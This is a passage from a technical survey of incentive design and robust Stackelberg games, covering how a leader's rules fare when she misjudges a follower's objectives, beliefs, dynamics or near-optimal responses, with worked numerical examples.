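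Misjudged objectives also matter when the leader and follower share the same goal. Suppose they must supply 2 units in total and want to share the work equally. If the leader supplies u and the follower v, their common cost is (u + v − 2)² + (u − v)², which is zero at u = v = 1. The follower mistakenly believes that the total should be a. If the leader supplies 1 unit, the follower supplies a/2, and the team's cost is half the square of his error about the total. If she instead announces that she will supply 2 − v, he can no longer change the total, only how equally they share the work, so he supplies 1 unit whatever the value of a.

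Although this rule is affine, deterministic and scalar, the leader could still choose its slope. At a common optimum, a small change in either action has no first-order effect on the cost, so every slope works on the nominal model and she can choose one purely for its insensitivity. However, one slope cannot protect against everything, and the same rule no longer keeps the follower at 1 if he also misjudges how they should share the work.

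Cansever and Başar's *Near-Optimum Incentive Policies in Stochastic Team Problems with Discrepancies in Goal Perceptions* (1984) treats the general problem. One member of a two-person team perceives the common goal differently, in a way that a finite list of parameters describes. The higher-ranking member does not know about the discrepancy but, with suitable information, can still design a policy that brings the original team cost arbitrarily close to its optimum. According to Cruz and Başar, the formulation also covers continuous-time control problems with several decentralised controllers, some of which may have the wrong parameters in their models.

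An insensitive rule suppresses the follower's opinion even when he is right. If the colleagues need 2.5 units, the leader's announcement that she will supply 2 − v keeps the total at 2, so the follower can't correct her mistake. Van Tonningen's (1984) master's thesis on military command, *Incentive Control For A Tactical Air Control System*, has the leader ask before intervening whether the discrepancy is large enough to worry about and whether her own perception of the parameter is more appropriate than the follower's.

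### Three levels of hierarchy

*Stochastic Incentive Problems with Partial Dynamic Information and Multiple Levels of Hierarchy* (Başar, 1989) extends the construction to a leader with two followers, one above the other. The leader announces a rule, the upper follower then announces his own rule to the lower one, and the lower follower acts. The leader sees only a weighted sum of the two followers' actions, with random weights that she learns and the followers do not. Başar proves that, under certain conditions on concavity and information, a rule that is linear in this sum leads both followers to the actions she wants. Her rule can influence the lower follower even if nothing she does affects him directly, because it changes what the upper follower wants from him.

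The upper follower's rule is generally not unique, because he observes something that the lower follower does not. Başar points out that this leaves room for further criteria, such as making performance less sensitive to parameters in the lower follower's utility function. In his market example, a government sets the price, a state enterprise is the upper follower and a private firm is the lower one. The government's rule has four coefficients, which must satisfy three equations. Başar uses the remaining freedom to make two coefficients equal, but he could have used it to reduce sensitivity.

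As in the quadratic example, the leader relies on the followers' ignorance. They generally must be unable to predict the weights in the sum, although they do need to know the probabilities. Başar finds it "perhaps ironical" that the leader does better the less the followers know about the consequences of their actions. He expects that a leader who did not learn the weights either, or who lacked access to the followers' observations, could at best obtain asymptotic results in a repeated game, with a rule that includes learning.

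### When the leader sees the follower only some of the time

Cansever and Başar assume that the leader always sees what the follower does. Sanjari and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the follower makes a private observation, sends the leader a message about it and takes an action. The leader sees the true observation and the action only at random. When she sees both, she can respond to a deviation from the desired action, and when she sees the observation, she can respond to a false message. Their Theorem 1 shows that, if she knows the follower's cost and the relevant probabilities, a rule of this kind makes him report honestly and act as she wants.

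The follower must not know whether the leader is watching. If he knew that she was not, the terms that penalise deviations would disappear from his cost function, and she would generally lose the ability to influence him. The less often she monitors, the more strongly she must respond to the deviations she sees. In the quadratic example of Sanjari and colleagues, the coefficients on deviations are inversely proportional to the probability of monitoring.

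Theorem 2 adds the unknown parameter, for which the leader has a nominal value. She can set any chosen number of derivatives of the follower's response with respect to the parameter to zero at that value, while keeping the best attainable performance there. The follower's cost must be strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable, and his response must be differentiable in the parameter. The leader's own observation must still have infinitely many possible values given what the follower observes, which gives her enough slopes to satisfy all the conditions. The theorem also excludes cases where inducing the desired action conflicts with insensitivity, as it did above when the leader wanted u = −z.

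The result concerns the follower's response, but Sanjari and colleagues expect the leader's performance to vary slowly too, under suitable continuity assumptions. Their numerical example supports this. The same error that raises the leader's cost from 0.139 to 0.164 under an ordinary affine rule leaves it at 0.139 under the insensitive one. As in the example with slopes −3 and 1, the parameter disappears because the slope, weighted by the probability of monitoring, averages −1 for every observation the follower might make. Sanjari and colleagues compare only one alternative rule at one wrong value, and they do not report the leader's cost under the insensitive rule when the follower makes mistakes.

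That loss may be large when the leader rarely sees the follower's action. In the example with state z, suppose she sees it with probability p and otherwise takes her planned action, −z/2. To keep him at v = 1 for every a, she needs slopes of −3/p and 1/p. Her average loss from an accidental deviation e is then (1 + 5/p)e². If she sees his action one time in ten, this is 51e², compared with 6e² when she always sees it. A leader who can rarely check the follower's action should therefore be more cautious about this kind of protection.

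Sometimes the follower voluntarily reveals what he knows. *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (2025) gives an example with two possible states. If the first has probability 0.75, revealing the state lowers the follower's expected cost from 2 to 1.75 and the leader's from 2 to 1. If its probability is below one half, the follower gains nothing by revealing anything. In another version of the game, the leader pays for a monitoring channel and chooses its accuracy.

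### Curvature and threats

A leader without private information can still add curvature. In the payment example, suppose she subtracts R(v − 1)² from the payment:

u = 2(v − 1) − R(v − 1)².

The follower's cost is now (v − a)² − 2(v − 1) + R(v − 1)², and his best response is

v = 1 + a/(1 + R).

With R = 9, a follower whose a is 0.5 works 1.05 units instead of 1.5. The extra term does not affect marginal pay at v = 1, so a follower with a = 0 still chooses 1 and receives nothing.

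A larger R hurts a follower who cannot control his action exactly. If he aims at 1 but his work varies around it with variance s², the variation lowers his expected payoff by (1 + R)s². With R = 9, that is ten times the loss under the affine rule. If he can leave, the leader has to compensate him with a higher base payment. She gets most of this back through the penalties, and if he cares only about averages, a larger R does not raise her expected payment. If he dislikes risk, she also has to pay him for bearing it.

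As R grows without limit, the follower's response error goes to zero, but even a tiny slip becomes extremely expensive for him. In the limit, the rule is a threat strategy. A penalty with a sharp corner, such as K|v − 1|, gives exact protection without such extreme penalties. The follower's marginal pay then drops by 2K as he passes 1, so he chooses exactly 1 whenever a lies between −K/2 and K/2. With K = 1, this range is −0.5 to 0.5. Outside it, his action moves away from 1 gradually, without the jump that a fixed fine causes, so a follower with a = 0.7 works 1.2 units.

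The quadratic penalty needs R = 49 to hold the same followers within 0.01 of the desired action. At that value, it penalizes large slips more than the penalty with a corner does, and very small slips less. A follower with a = 0 loses 0.5 from a slip of 0.1 under the quadratic penalty, compared with 0.11 under the penalty with a corner. For a slip of 0.01, the losses are 0.005 and about 0.01.

Van Tonningen compares these two kinds of penalty in a simplified model of an air control system. A local unit chooses the rate r at which it processes its n "customers", and its performance is r(2 − e^(βnr)). With n = 10 and β = 0.01, the best rate is 3.75, but the unit's commander believes that β is 0.008 and would choose 4.69. The control centre can respond by assigning more customers. It cannot use an affine rule, because that would reduce the workload on one side of the desired rate and the centre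 cannot assign fewer than 10 customers.

The centre announces a penalty with a corner, n = 10 + 5|r − 3.75|. A commander who believes β is anywhere between 0.006 and 0.012 then chooses exactly 3.75. Under the smooth alternative, n = 10 + 10(r − 3.75)², the commander with β = 0.008 chooses 3.82. Van Tonningen concludes that the corner makes the choice completely insensitive to β over a range, while the quadratic penalty leaves it slightly sensitive but is easier to analyse. To set the size of either penalty, the centre needs to know only a range for β.

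Strengthening a penalty can make it less safe. When Van Tonningen raises the coefficient on the corner penalty from 5 to 17, a second, lower peak appears in the commander's objective. By his formula it lies at a rate of about 0.9, where performance is 0.43, compared with 2.44 at the desired rate. A commander who compares all the rates still chooses 3.75, but one who starts from a low rate and makes small improvements could get stuck at the lower peak. Van Tonningen therefore looks for a coefficient large enough to cover the range of β but too small to create the second peak. The coefficient on the quadratic penalty also has an upper limit, because above about 22 the centre would assign extra customers to units already within its tolerance.

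If the leader can list the kinds of follower she might face, she can design the whole rule around them. Su, Baldi and De Schutter (2016), in *Optimal Nonlinear Solutions for Reverse Stackelberg Games with Incomplete Information*, assume that she knows the possible types and their probabilities. She chooses a desired pair for each type so that no type prefers to leave or to take another type's pair. Then she searches numerically for a curve that passes through all the pairs and offers no type anything better than its own. The curve is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, and she optimises the weights.

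The example has two follower types, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the two desired pairs are almost identical. The computed curves pass through both pairs, but on some of them one type can still do better at another point, because the algorithm checks only a finite set of follower actions. Adding more functions reduces these violations. The approach handles followers with irregular, non-concave utility functions, for whom a tangent line may not work. But its guarantee covers only the listed types, and the construction does not limit how far a follower of another type might move.

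## When the follower's beliefs or the system's dynamics differ from the leader's model

Even when a leader knows exactly what the follower wants, he can act in a way she did not plan for, because he may assign different probabilities to events than she does, or the system may respond to their actions in a way she did not foresee. Some differences in belief have the same effect as an error about his objective, but others change which announcement is best for her, even when the disagreement is tiny. Control theorists have a well-developed method for guarding against errors in the dynamics, which is to treat the disturbance as an opponent. In incentive games, this method relies on the follower planning for the same opponent.

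### Beliefs that work like preferences

Suppose the follower in the payment example works more willingly in good weather, so that a is 0.5 on a good day and −0.5 on a bad one, and he must choose v before he knows the weather. The leader thinks both are equally likely, so she takes the average a to be 0 and announces u = 2(v − 1). If he puts the probability of good weather at 0.6, his expected cost is (v − 0.1)² − u plus a constant, and he works 1.1 units. A follower with the leader's beliefs and an a that is always 0.1 higher would do the same, so she cannot tell the two apart by watching them work. However, a forecast that the leader and follower both trust would correct only the first follower.

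The follower may also have the wrong beliefs about the leader. Suppose a is 0 again and she checks his work half the time. She pays 4(v − 1) when she checks and nothing otherwise, which gives him the right incentive on average. If he thinks she checks 40 per cent of the time, his expected pay rises by 1.6 per unit of work instead of 2, and he works 0.8 units.

In both cases his action changes smoothly with his beliefs, so the leader's loss grows as it does when she misjudges a.

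### Partners who use different models

Başar's *Stochastic Multimodeling for Teams in a Game-Theoretic Framework* (1985) studies decision makers with slightly different probability models, who may disagree about the random quantities in the dynamics or in their own measurements. According to Cruz and Başar, the outcome depends on the solution concept. The Nash equilibrium, in which nobody commits in advance and each player's policy is best given the other's, stays well posed when the players' models diverge. The team solution and the hierarchical solution, in which one player leads, "lead to bifurcation" once the players depart from the common model.

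Even a small difference between the leader's and follower's beliefs can reduce the leader's optimal linear rules from infinitely many to one. Take the team from the previous section that must supply 2 units and share the work equally, with cost (u + v − 2)² + (u − v)². Suppose the required total is now uncertain, with an average of 2. If both members believe this, the leader can still announce u = 1 + s(v − 1) with any slope s. If the follower believes that the average is 2 + ε, only the slope −1 still makes him choose v = 1, however small ε is.

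By her own beliefs, however, she loses only ε²(1 + s)²/(2 + 2s²) with slope s, which is never more than ε². So the best rule can change abruptly even though keeping the old one barely increases her loss.

### Why commitment can make a solution fragile

Sarıtaş, Gezici and Yüksel (2018), in *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game*, find a similar contrast in a game where the leader sends information instead of payments. The leader (the sender) chooses a signal level for each of two possible states of the world, 0 and 1, within a power limit. The follower (the receiver) sees the level for the true state plus normally distributed noise and guesses the state. The two may have different priors, the probabilities they assign to the states before any signal arrives. With commitment, the sender knows the receiver's prior and announces her levels first. Without commitment, the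 players choose simultaneously and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

If the players have the same priors and costs (the team case), the sender almost always separates the levels as far as the power limit allows. Sarıtaş and colleagues then change the sender's priors and costs slightly. The Nash equilibrium stays informative, but under commitment the sender may switch to sending the same level in both states, which gives the receiver no information. They conclude that behaviour near the team case is robust in the Nash equilibrium but not under commitment.

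The reason is easiest to see when both players simply want the guess to be right. Let d be the distance between the two levels, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Let p be the sender's probability of state 0 and τ the receiver's odds of state 0 against state 1. He guesses 1 only if the signal is at least τ times as likely in state 1 as in state 0. When the sender increases d, her probability of a wrong guess changes in proportion to

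−½[p + (1 − p)τ] − (ln τ/d²)[(1 − p)τ − p].

The first term is the effect of a clearer signal when the receiver keeps his cutoff fixed. It is always negative, so a clearer signal helps. Without commitment, the sender considers only this effect, so her prior doesn't matter. With commitment, she also considers how he will move his cutoff when she changes the levels. The second term measures that effect. It is zero when the priors agree, because he then places the cutoff where she would. If the priors differ, it can have either sign, and dividing by d² makes it large when d is small.

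For example, suppose the receiver thinks state 0 has probability 0.6 and the sender thinks it has probability 0.65. The sender then thinks the receiver is too ready to guess 1. A weak signal would sometimes persuade him to guess 1 when she thinks he should stay with 0, so she may prefer to tell him nothing, though a strong signal is still worth sending. The table shows the threshold below which her strongest possible signal is too weak to send.

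| Sender's probability of state 0 (the receiver's is 0.6) | Sends nothing if the largest possible d is below |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.601 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | never |

The fragility is therefore more limited than the general statement implies. For any fixed signal strength, a small enough disagreement about the priors changes nothing, and disagreement in one direction never silences the sender. Overlooking the disagreement also does little harm. If the sender whose prior is 0.65 sends her strongest signal anyway, her probability of a wrong guess rises from 0.350 to at most 0.353.

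Sarıtaş and colleagues show that commitment also has an advantage in these games, since it guarantees that an equilibrium exists. In another version, the sender wants the receiver to guess correctly with probability α and incorrectly otherwise. If α is above one half, she sends the clearest possible signal whether or not she commits. If it is below one half, a committed sender sends nothing, while without commitment the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, because whenever the receiver settles on a way of guessing, the sender has a reason to change her signals, which gives him a reason to change his guessing.

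None of this contradicts the continuity theorem of Sanjari and colleagues, under which a leader's performance converges as her model of the follower approaches the truth. That theorem concerns her cost, whereas in the signaling game her behaviour jumps. The theorem also requires strictly convex costs, so it does not cover this game, where the receiver chooses between two guesses. A leader who worries about differing beliefs should therefore check whether her costs change much, as well as whether the optimal announcement changes.

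### Treating the disturbance as an opponent

The leader may also be wrong about how the system evolves. In H-infinity control, engineers add an unknown disturbance to the dynamics and limit how much damage it can do, without assigning it probabilities. In the simplest linear case, with a state x that changes over time, the system is

dx/dt = Ax + B₁u + B₂v + Ew,

where u is the leader's action, v the follower's and w the disturbance. The leader's cost accumulates at the rate Qx² + R₁u² + R₂v². The total is called the output energy, and the integral of w² is the disturbance energy. She chooses a number γ and requires that, when the system starts at x = 0, the output energy stays below γ² times the disturbance energy for every possible disturbance. A smaller γ means stronger protection.

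Xiang and Shi (2024), in *Three-Level Multi-Leader-Follower Incentive Stackelberg Differential Game with H∞ Constraint*, combine this requirement with incentive rules. Their company has one decision maker at the top, two managers below and three executives at the bottom, and nobody knows the disturbance. With one leader and one follower, the computation would run as follows:

1. As in the two-step method, the leader pretends that she controls both actions, but now the disturbance plays against her. It tries to raise the output energy but pays γ² for each unit of its own energy. The equilibrium of this game gives the desired actions and the worst disturbance, all as functions of the state.
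2. She announces an affine rule through the desired actions, with its slope still to be chosen.
3. She inserts the rule and the worst disturbance into the follower's problem and chooses the slope so that his best response is the desired action.

In the three-level company, the managers then announce rules to the executives in the same way. If suitable slopes exist, everyone does what the top decision maker wants and the system satisfies the bound.

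In one example, the system is dx/dt = u + v + w, the leader's cost rate is x² + u² + v², and the game runs long enough for the best responses to be constant multiples of x. With γ = 1, the first step gives u = −x and v = −x as the desired actions and w = x as the worst disturbance. When both players take the desired actions, the output energy is at most 0.75 times the disturbance energy, below the bound of 1.

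If the leader had ignored disturbances, she would have chosen u = v = −0.71x. Starting from x = 1 with no disturbance, her total cost is 0.71 with that design and 0.75 with the robust one. Under a constant disturbance of 1, her cost per unit of time eventually reaches 1 with that design and 0.75 with the robust one. Stronger protection, with γ = 0.77, lowers the cost under the constant disturbance to 0.58 but raises the cost without a disturbance to 1.03. As γ approaches 0.71, the required actions grow without limit.

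### What the bound assumes about the follower

Now let the follower's cost rate be x² + 3v², so that he also dislikes deviations of the state from zero but finds effort expensive. The third step gives a slope of one half, and the leader announces

u = −x + ½(v + x).

If the follower does less than his share to push the state back to zero, the leader does less too. Under this rule and the worst disturbance, his total cost is twice the square of the starting state plus three times the integral of (v + x)². He minimises it by choosing v = −x, as she wants.

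This calculation uses the follower's objective and his expectation that w = x. If the leader is wrong about either, the follower responds differently and the bound may fail.

| Actual follower | His action | Her action under the rule | Largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | −x | −x | 0.75 |
| Effort costs him 6v² instead of 3v² | −0.86x | −0.93x | 0.81 |
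| Expects no disturbance | −0.33x | −0.67x | 1.56 |
| Does not care about x | 0 | −0.5x | 5 |

A scheme designed to withstand disturbances can still fail when the leader's model of the follower's objective is wrong. The design tolerates a follower whose objective penalizes effort twice as heavily as the leader assumed, but the method does not guarantee this. If the follower does not care about the state, the ratio is five times the guaranteed limit. The incentive rule makes the ratio worse in this case because it has the leader withdraw half her own effort when the follower does nothing. If she had kept u = −x regardless of what he did, the ratio would have been 2.

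Counting the follower's unexpected behaviour as part of w may not protect the leader, because the bound limits damage only in proportion to the disturbance energy. A follower who withholds effort whenever the state is off target generates more of that energy the further the state drifts. He also changes the leader's action through the rule, which an outside disturbance does not do directly.

In the third row of the table, the follower has the objective the leader assumed but does not share her pessimism about disturbances. He expects the state to return to zero more easily than she does, so he does only a third of the work she planned for him. A leader who designs for the worst case therefore needs to know whether the follower does too.

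The follower's caution matters even when the leader does not use an incentive rule. In *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Game with Asymmetric Informational Uncertainties* (Xiang and Shi, 2024), the two players have opposite interests and the leader announces a course of action. Two disturbances affect the system. The leader observes one of them, while the follower observes neither and plans for the worst combination. A parameter in his objective determines how large a disturbance he guards against. The leader predicts his response before choosing her action, so she must know this parameter as well as his ordinary costs.

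In the three-level game, the slopes also depend on the system's starting state, so a leader who misjudges that state may announce the wrong rule even if she is right about everyone's objectives.

### Many followers at once

A government that sets taxes or a platform that sets drivers' pay cannot design a separate rule for each person. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) models one leader and N followers with identical cost functions. Each follower's state has its own random noise, and an unknown disturbance enters the equation for the leader's state. To make the problem manageable, the paper uses a mean-field approximation, which replaces the followers' average state with the value it would approach in an infinite population.

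The leader's response to each follower is then the sum of three terms, which are proportional to his action, her own state and the average state of the population. She uses the same coefficients for every follower. As before, she first computes the desired average actions against the worst disturbance, then chooses the coefficients so that the followers' average response matches them. The method requires γ to be above a certain threshold.

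Xiang and Shi prove that the leader's cost under the approximate strategies differs from the best worst-case cost by at most an amount of order 1/√N, where N is the number of followers. This bound shrinks as N grows because the followers' individual noise averages out. Having more followers does not correct for errors about what they want, because the leader's coefficients depend on their cost weights. If she misjudges a weight they all share, they all deviate in the same direction.

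### Rules computed from a simplified model

A leader may also knowingly use an oversimplified model because the full one is too hard to solve. She may combine many variables into a few totals (aggregation) or treat fast-changing variables as if they settled immediately (singular perturbation). Cruz and Başar warn that with several decision makers, these simplifications may be ill posed unless each one's observations in the simple model match those in the full one. This inconsistency does not arise with a single decision maker.

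For example, suppose a follower works v₁ units in the morning and v₂ in the afternoon, at a cost of v₁² + v₂² − u. The leader wants one unit in each half of the day. Since he would spread his work evenly, she simplifies the model to a single total v with cost v²/2 − u. The correct slope at v = 2 is 2, so she announces u = 2(v − 2). If she observes the total, the simplification does no harm, and he works one unit in each half.

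Now suppose she can observe only the morning's work, v₁. This makes no difference in her simplified model, where the total is always twice the morning's work, so she pays 2(2v₁ − 2). The actual follower works two units in the morning and none in the afternoon. She pays him 4 instead of nothing, believing he has worked four units. Her assumption that he spreads his work evenly was accurate until she based a payment on it. The simple model would have been safe for someone working for himself, who would have no reason to abandon the even split.

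Aggregation can work well when everyone shares a goal. In *An Approach to Decentralized Control of Large Scale Systems Using Aggregation Methods* (1985), Saksena and Cruz split a team problem with N controllers into one small problem for the whole team and N separate local problems. Each controller's action has three parts: one makes the aggregation valid, one controls the controller's own subsystem, and one controls the variables that connect the subsystems. Cruz and Başar report that the combined policy is robust to changes in the dynamics and the cost function. But this result is for a team, whose members have no reason to exploit what the simplified model leaves out.

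## Leaving a margin for a follower who is only nearly optimal

In the payment example, a follower who does not mind losing 0.01 works between 0.9 and 1.1 units, so his nearly optimal response is also close to the one the leader wants. But when he has only a few actions to choose from, complying with a rule and breaking it may be almost equally good for him but very different for her. The leader can protect herself by making the action she wants better for him than the harmful ones by some margin. Game theorists have worked out how much this margin reduces her payoff and when it is enough.

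### Why the best announcement sits on a tie

Suppose the leader announces that she will inspect with probability x, whatever the follower does, and he then complies or cheats. Her random choice between inspecting and not inspecting is called a mixed strategy. Complying earns him 0. Cheating earns him 1 if she does not inspect and −4 if she does. The leader gets 0 if he cheats. If he complies, she gets 1 if she does not inspect and 0.5 if she does.

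Cheating is worth (1 − x) − 4x = 1 − 5x to him, so he prefers to comply when x is above 0.20. As long as he complies, her payoff is 1 − x/2, so she wants to inspect as little as possible. She therefore chooses x = 0.20, where the two actions are equally good for him. She gets 0.90 if he complies and 0 if he cheats.

In most games with finitely many actions, the leader's optimal mixed strategy leaves the follower indifferent between his best response and another action. For any fixed follower action, the leader's expected payoff is linear in her probabilities. Among the mixed strategies that make this action his best response, an optimal one therefore lies at a corner of the set. At most corners, another action is equally good for him, but he may have a strict preference at a corner where she plays one of her own actions for certain.

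The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which the abstract of *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* calls unlikely for real followers. Defenders of the assumption reply that the leader can usually break the tie herself while giving up almost nothing. If she inspects with probability 0.201, complying becomes strictly better for the follower, and she still gets 0.8995. But he then loses only 0.005 by cheating, so she could still lose her entire payoff if either of them makes a small mistake.

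Assuming that he breaks ties against her creates a different problem: she gets 0 at x = 0.20 and almost 0.90 just above it, so no inspection probability is best. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), which replaces plain averages with measures of risk, shows that breaking the tie herself by changing her commitment slightly may not work either. In one example, the leader wants a response of 1/2, but every other commitment that gives the follower a single best response makes that response 0 or 1, so a slight change cannot get him close to 1/2.

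### Planning for every nearly optimal action

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han, Wu and Xu assume that the follower may choose any action whose payoff to him is less than δ below his best. Write π_F(x, j) for his expected payoff when the leader plays the mixed strategy x and he plays action j, and π_L(x, j) for hers. His near-optimal responses are

B(x) = all actions j with π_F(x, j) > max π_F(x, ·) − δ.

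The leader expects the worst of these for her, so she chooses x to maximise

the minimum of π_L(x, j) over all j in B(x).

The solution is a robust Stackelberg equilibrium. With δ = 0.1 in the inspection game, the leader must make cheating at least 0.1 worse for the follower than complying. This requires 5x − 1 ≥ 0.1, so she inspects with probability x = 0.22 and secures a payoff of 0.89. She gives up 0.01 to avoid a possible loss of 0.90. The extra inspections are worth it if the probability that the follower would cheat at 0.20 but not at 0.22 is above about 1.1 per cent.

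The strict inequality in the definition matters because, if B(x) also contained actions exactly δ below the best, cheating would still count as near-optimal at x = 0.22. The leader would have to inspect with a probability slightly above 0.22, and again no probability would be best. With the strict inequality, Gan and colleagues prove that a solution exists in every finite game for every positive δ. They note that a close variant, which Pita and colleagues studied in 2010, may have no solution.

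The leader could be even more cautious and plan for the worst of all the follower's actions, including those that would hurt him badly. In one game from the paper, she has three options:

- The first gives her 1 or 1/4, depending on which of two equally good actions he takes.
- The second gives her 1/2 for either of these actions.
- The third gives her 1/4 whatever he does.

He also has a third action, which gives her nothing under her first two options but lowers his payoff by 1/2. She picks the first option if she assumes he breaks ties in her favor, and the third if she assumes he might take any action, including the worst one for her. Either choice guarantees her only 1/4. If she rules out only actions that lower his payoff by at least δ, for any δ up to 1/2, she picks the second option and guarantees herself 1/2.

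The leader also does not have to rule out every action she dislikes. Suppose her best option gives her 0.5 if the follower takes one action and 0.45 if he takes another that he likes equally well. To make the second action 0.1 worse for him, she would have to use an option that gives her nothing a fifth of the time, which would lower her payoff to 0.4, so she does better to accept the risk of getting 0.45.

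### How much the margin costs

How much the leader loses by leaving a margin depends on how strongly she can influence the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this influence by the inducibility gap Δ, the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for him than every other by at least Δ. In the inspection game, she can make complying better by up to 4 if she always inspects, and cheating better by up to 1 if she never does. Δ is the smaller of these, 1.

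She may use a different strategy for each action. A formula that follows the definition in the paper instead requires one strategy to work for all actions at once. Its value can never be positive, since two actions cannot each be better than the other.

If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, she can secure at least

standard payoff − δ/Δ,

where the standard payoff is what she gets in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. To prove this, let x* be her strategy in that equilibrium and j* the action she wants from the follower. By the definition of the gap, she also has a strategy y under which j* beats all his other actions by at least Δ. She plays y with probability δ/Δ and x* the rest of the time.

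Under x*, action j* is at least as good for him as any other. Expected payoffs under the mixture are weighted averages, so j* now beats every other action by at least

(1 − δ/Δ) × 0 + (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ.

No other action is near-optimal, so the follower plays j*. The leader receives her standard payoff with probability 1 − δ/Δ and at least 0 otherwise. Since the standard payoff is at most 1, she loses at most δ/Δ.

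In the inspection game, x* is an inspection probability of 0.20, and y can be a probability of 0.40, at which cheating leaves the follower worse off by 1. With δ = 0.1, the leader puts a weight of 0.9 on x* and 0.1 on y, so she inspects with probability 0.22. She secures 0.89, but the bound guarantees her only 0.80 because it allows for y giving her nothing. In this game, y gives her 0.80 when the follower complies.

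The proof uses only the leader's ability to induce the action she wants, so she can often replace Δ with the margin for that action. For compliance this margin is 4, which raises the guarantee to 0.9 − 0.1/4 = 0.875. How strongly she could encourage cheating does not affect this guarantee.

### When a larger margin stops being affordable

As δ grows, the follower has more near-optimal actions, so the payoff the leader can secure never rises. If the gap is positive, this payoff approaches the standard one as δ goes to zero. Below the gap it also changes continuously. Increasing the margin from δ to δ′ costs her at most

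(δ′ − δ)/(Δ − δ).

The proof is almost the same as before. The leader starts from her robust strategy for δ and mixes in enough of a strategy that strongly favours the follower's best action. The bound weakens as δ approaches Δ because its denominator goes to zero.

Gan and colleagues call this continuity surprising, given how abruptly the follower can switch actions. It applies to the best payoff the leader can secure when she knows δ and adjusts her strategy to it. If her strategy stays fixed, her payoff can still drop suddenly. When she inspects with probability 0.22, for example, the payoff she can be sure of falls from 0.89 to 0 if the follower will accept a loss of 0.11 instead of 0.1. A margin lets her tolerate larger mistakes before her payoff collapses, but she still needs a realistic upper limit on their size.

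Once δ exceeds the gap, even the best payoff she can secure may drop abruptly. In another example from the paper, the leader and the follower each have five actions, and both receive nothing unless their actions match. Her payoffs for the five matches are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. His are ε, 2ε, 3ε, 4ε and 1, where ε is small. She can make his first action better than the others by at most ε, which is also the gap. As long as δ is no larger than ε, she plays her first action and secures 1. If δ is even slightly larger, he might choose a different action and leave her with nothing, so she switches to her second action and secures only 0.8.

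The leader's secured payoff does not have to jump exactly at the gap. In the inspection game, she can still secure 0.70 for δ = 2 by inspecting with probability 0.60. But once δ exceeds 4, even constant inspection does not rule out cheating, and her secured payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

The bound also requires a positive gap, which excludes games where one of the follower's actions is never his best choice. The leader could ignore such an action if he always optimised. Suppose he can comply carelessly, which always gives him 0.05 less than complying properly and gives her 0. A follower with δ = 0.1 might do this however often she inspects, so she can guarantee herself only 0. To do better, she would need a new option, such as a penalty for careless work.

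### Using the margin for errors about his payoffs

The same margin protects the leader when the follower optimises perfectly but she has misjudged what he wants. Suppose every payoff in her model of him is wrong by at most e. Her estimate of his expected payoff from each action is then also off by at most e, whatever mixed strategy she plays. In the worst case, complying is e worse for him than she thinks and cheating is e better, so her estimate of the difference between them is off by 2e. His true best response is therefore within 2e of the best in her model, so she can plan for δ = 2e. If he may also fall short of his true best by up to d, she should plan for d + 2e.

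Suppose she thinks the follower gains 1 from undetected cheating, but he actually gains 1.3. Inspecting with probability 0.22 does not stop him, because cheating is worth 0.78 × 1.3 − 0.22 × 4 = 0.134 to him. An error of e = 0.3 requires δ = 0.6 and an inspection probability of 0.32, which gives her 0.84.

| Inspection probability | What the follower in her model loses by cheating | Her payoff if the follower complies | What a follower who gains 1.3 does |
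|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | Cheats |
| 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.89 | Cheats |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | Complies |
| 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.84 | Complies |

At an inspection rate of 0.32, the leader is safe even if all the follower's payoffs are off by almost 0.3 in the worst direction. If they are off by exactly 0.3, he is indifferent again, so a cautious leader would inspect slightly more.

The margin also protects against misperception. If he thinks she inspects less often than she does, he overestimates the value of cheating by five times his error. Inspecting with probability 0.22 therefore deters him as long as he underestimates this probability by less than 0.02.

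A leader who learns the payoffs from data can shrink the margin as her estimates improve. Gan and colleagues assume that she can try every pair of actions and see noisy payoffs for both players. Once she has estimated every payoff to within e, she computes the robust strategy with a margin of δ + 2e in the estimated game. This guarantees her a payoff at most 2e below what she could have secured in the true game with a margin of δ + 4e, where the 2e loss accounts for errors in her estimates of her own payoffs. The number of samples she needs grows in proportion to 1/e², apart from a factor that depends on her desired confidence.

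When the gap is positive and the follower optimises exactly, this strategy brings the leader close to the standard payoff as her data accumulates. A margin tied to the size of the leader's error would also keep the follower in the payment example from leaving each time the leader improves her estimate. But if the leader needs a margin δ at or above the gap, more data may not help. For any sample size, Gan and colleagues construct games in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of falling short by 1/2.

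Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, propose a way to find strategies that withstand both kinds of error in games that never end. The players move along a graph, and the numbers on its edges determine their payoffs. The leader may have these numbers slightly wrong, and the follower may respond slightly suboptimally.

### Intervals for individual payoffs

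A margin of 2e allows for equal uncertainty in all the follower's payoffs. If the leader knows which ones are uncertain, she may need a smaller margin. Suppose she is unsure only about his gain from undetected cheating, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3. To deter a follower who gains 1.3, she needs 1.3(1 − x) − 4x ≤ 0, so x must be at least 0.245. Her payoff is then 0.877, compared with 0.84 under the 2e margin.

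Several researchers had used such intervals before Gan and colleagues. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) studied a leader who knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs and prepares for the worst case. They found that computing her best strategy exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every large case quickly.

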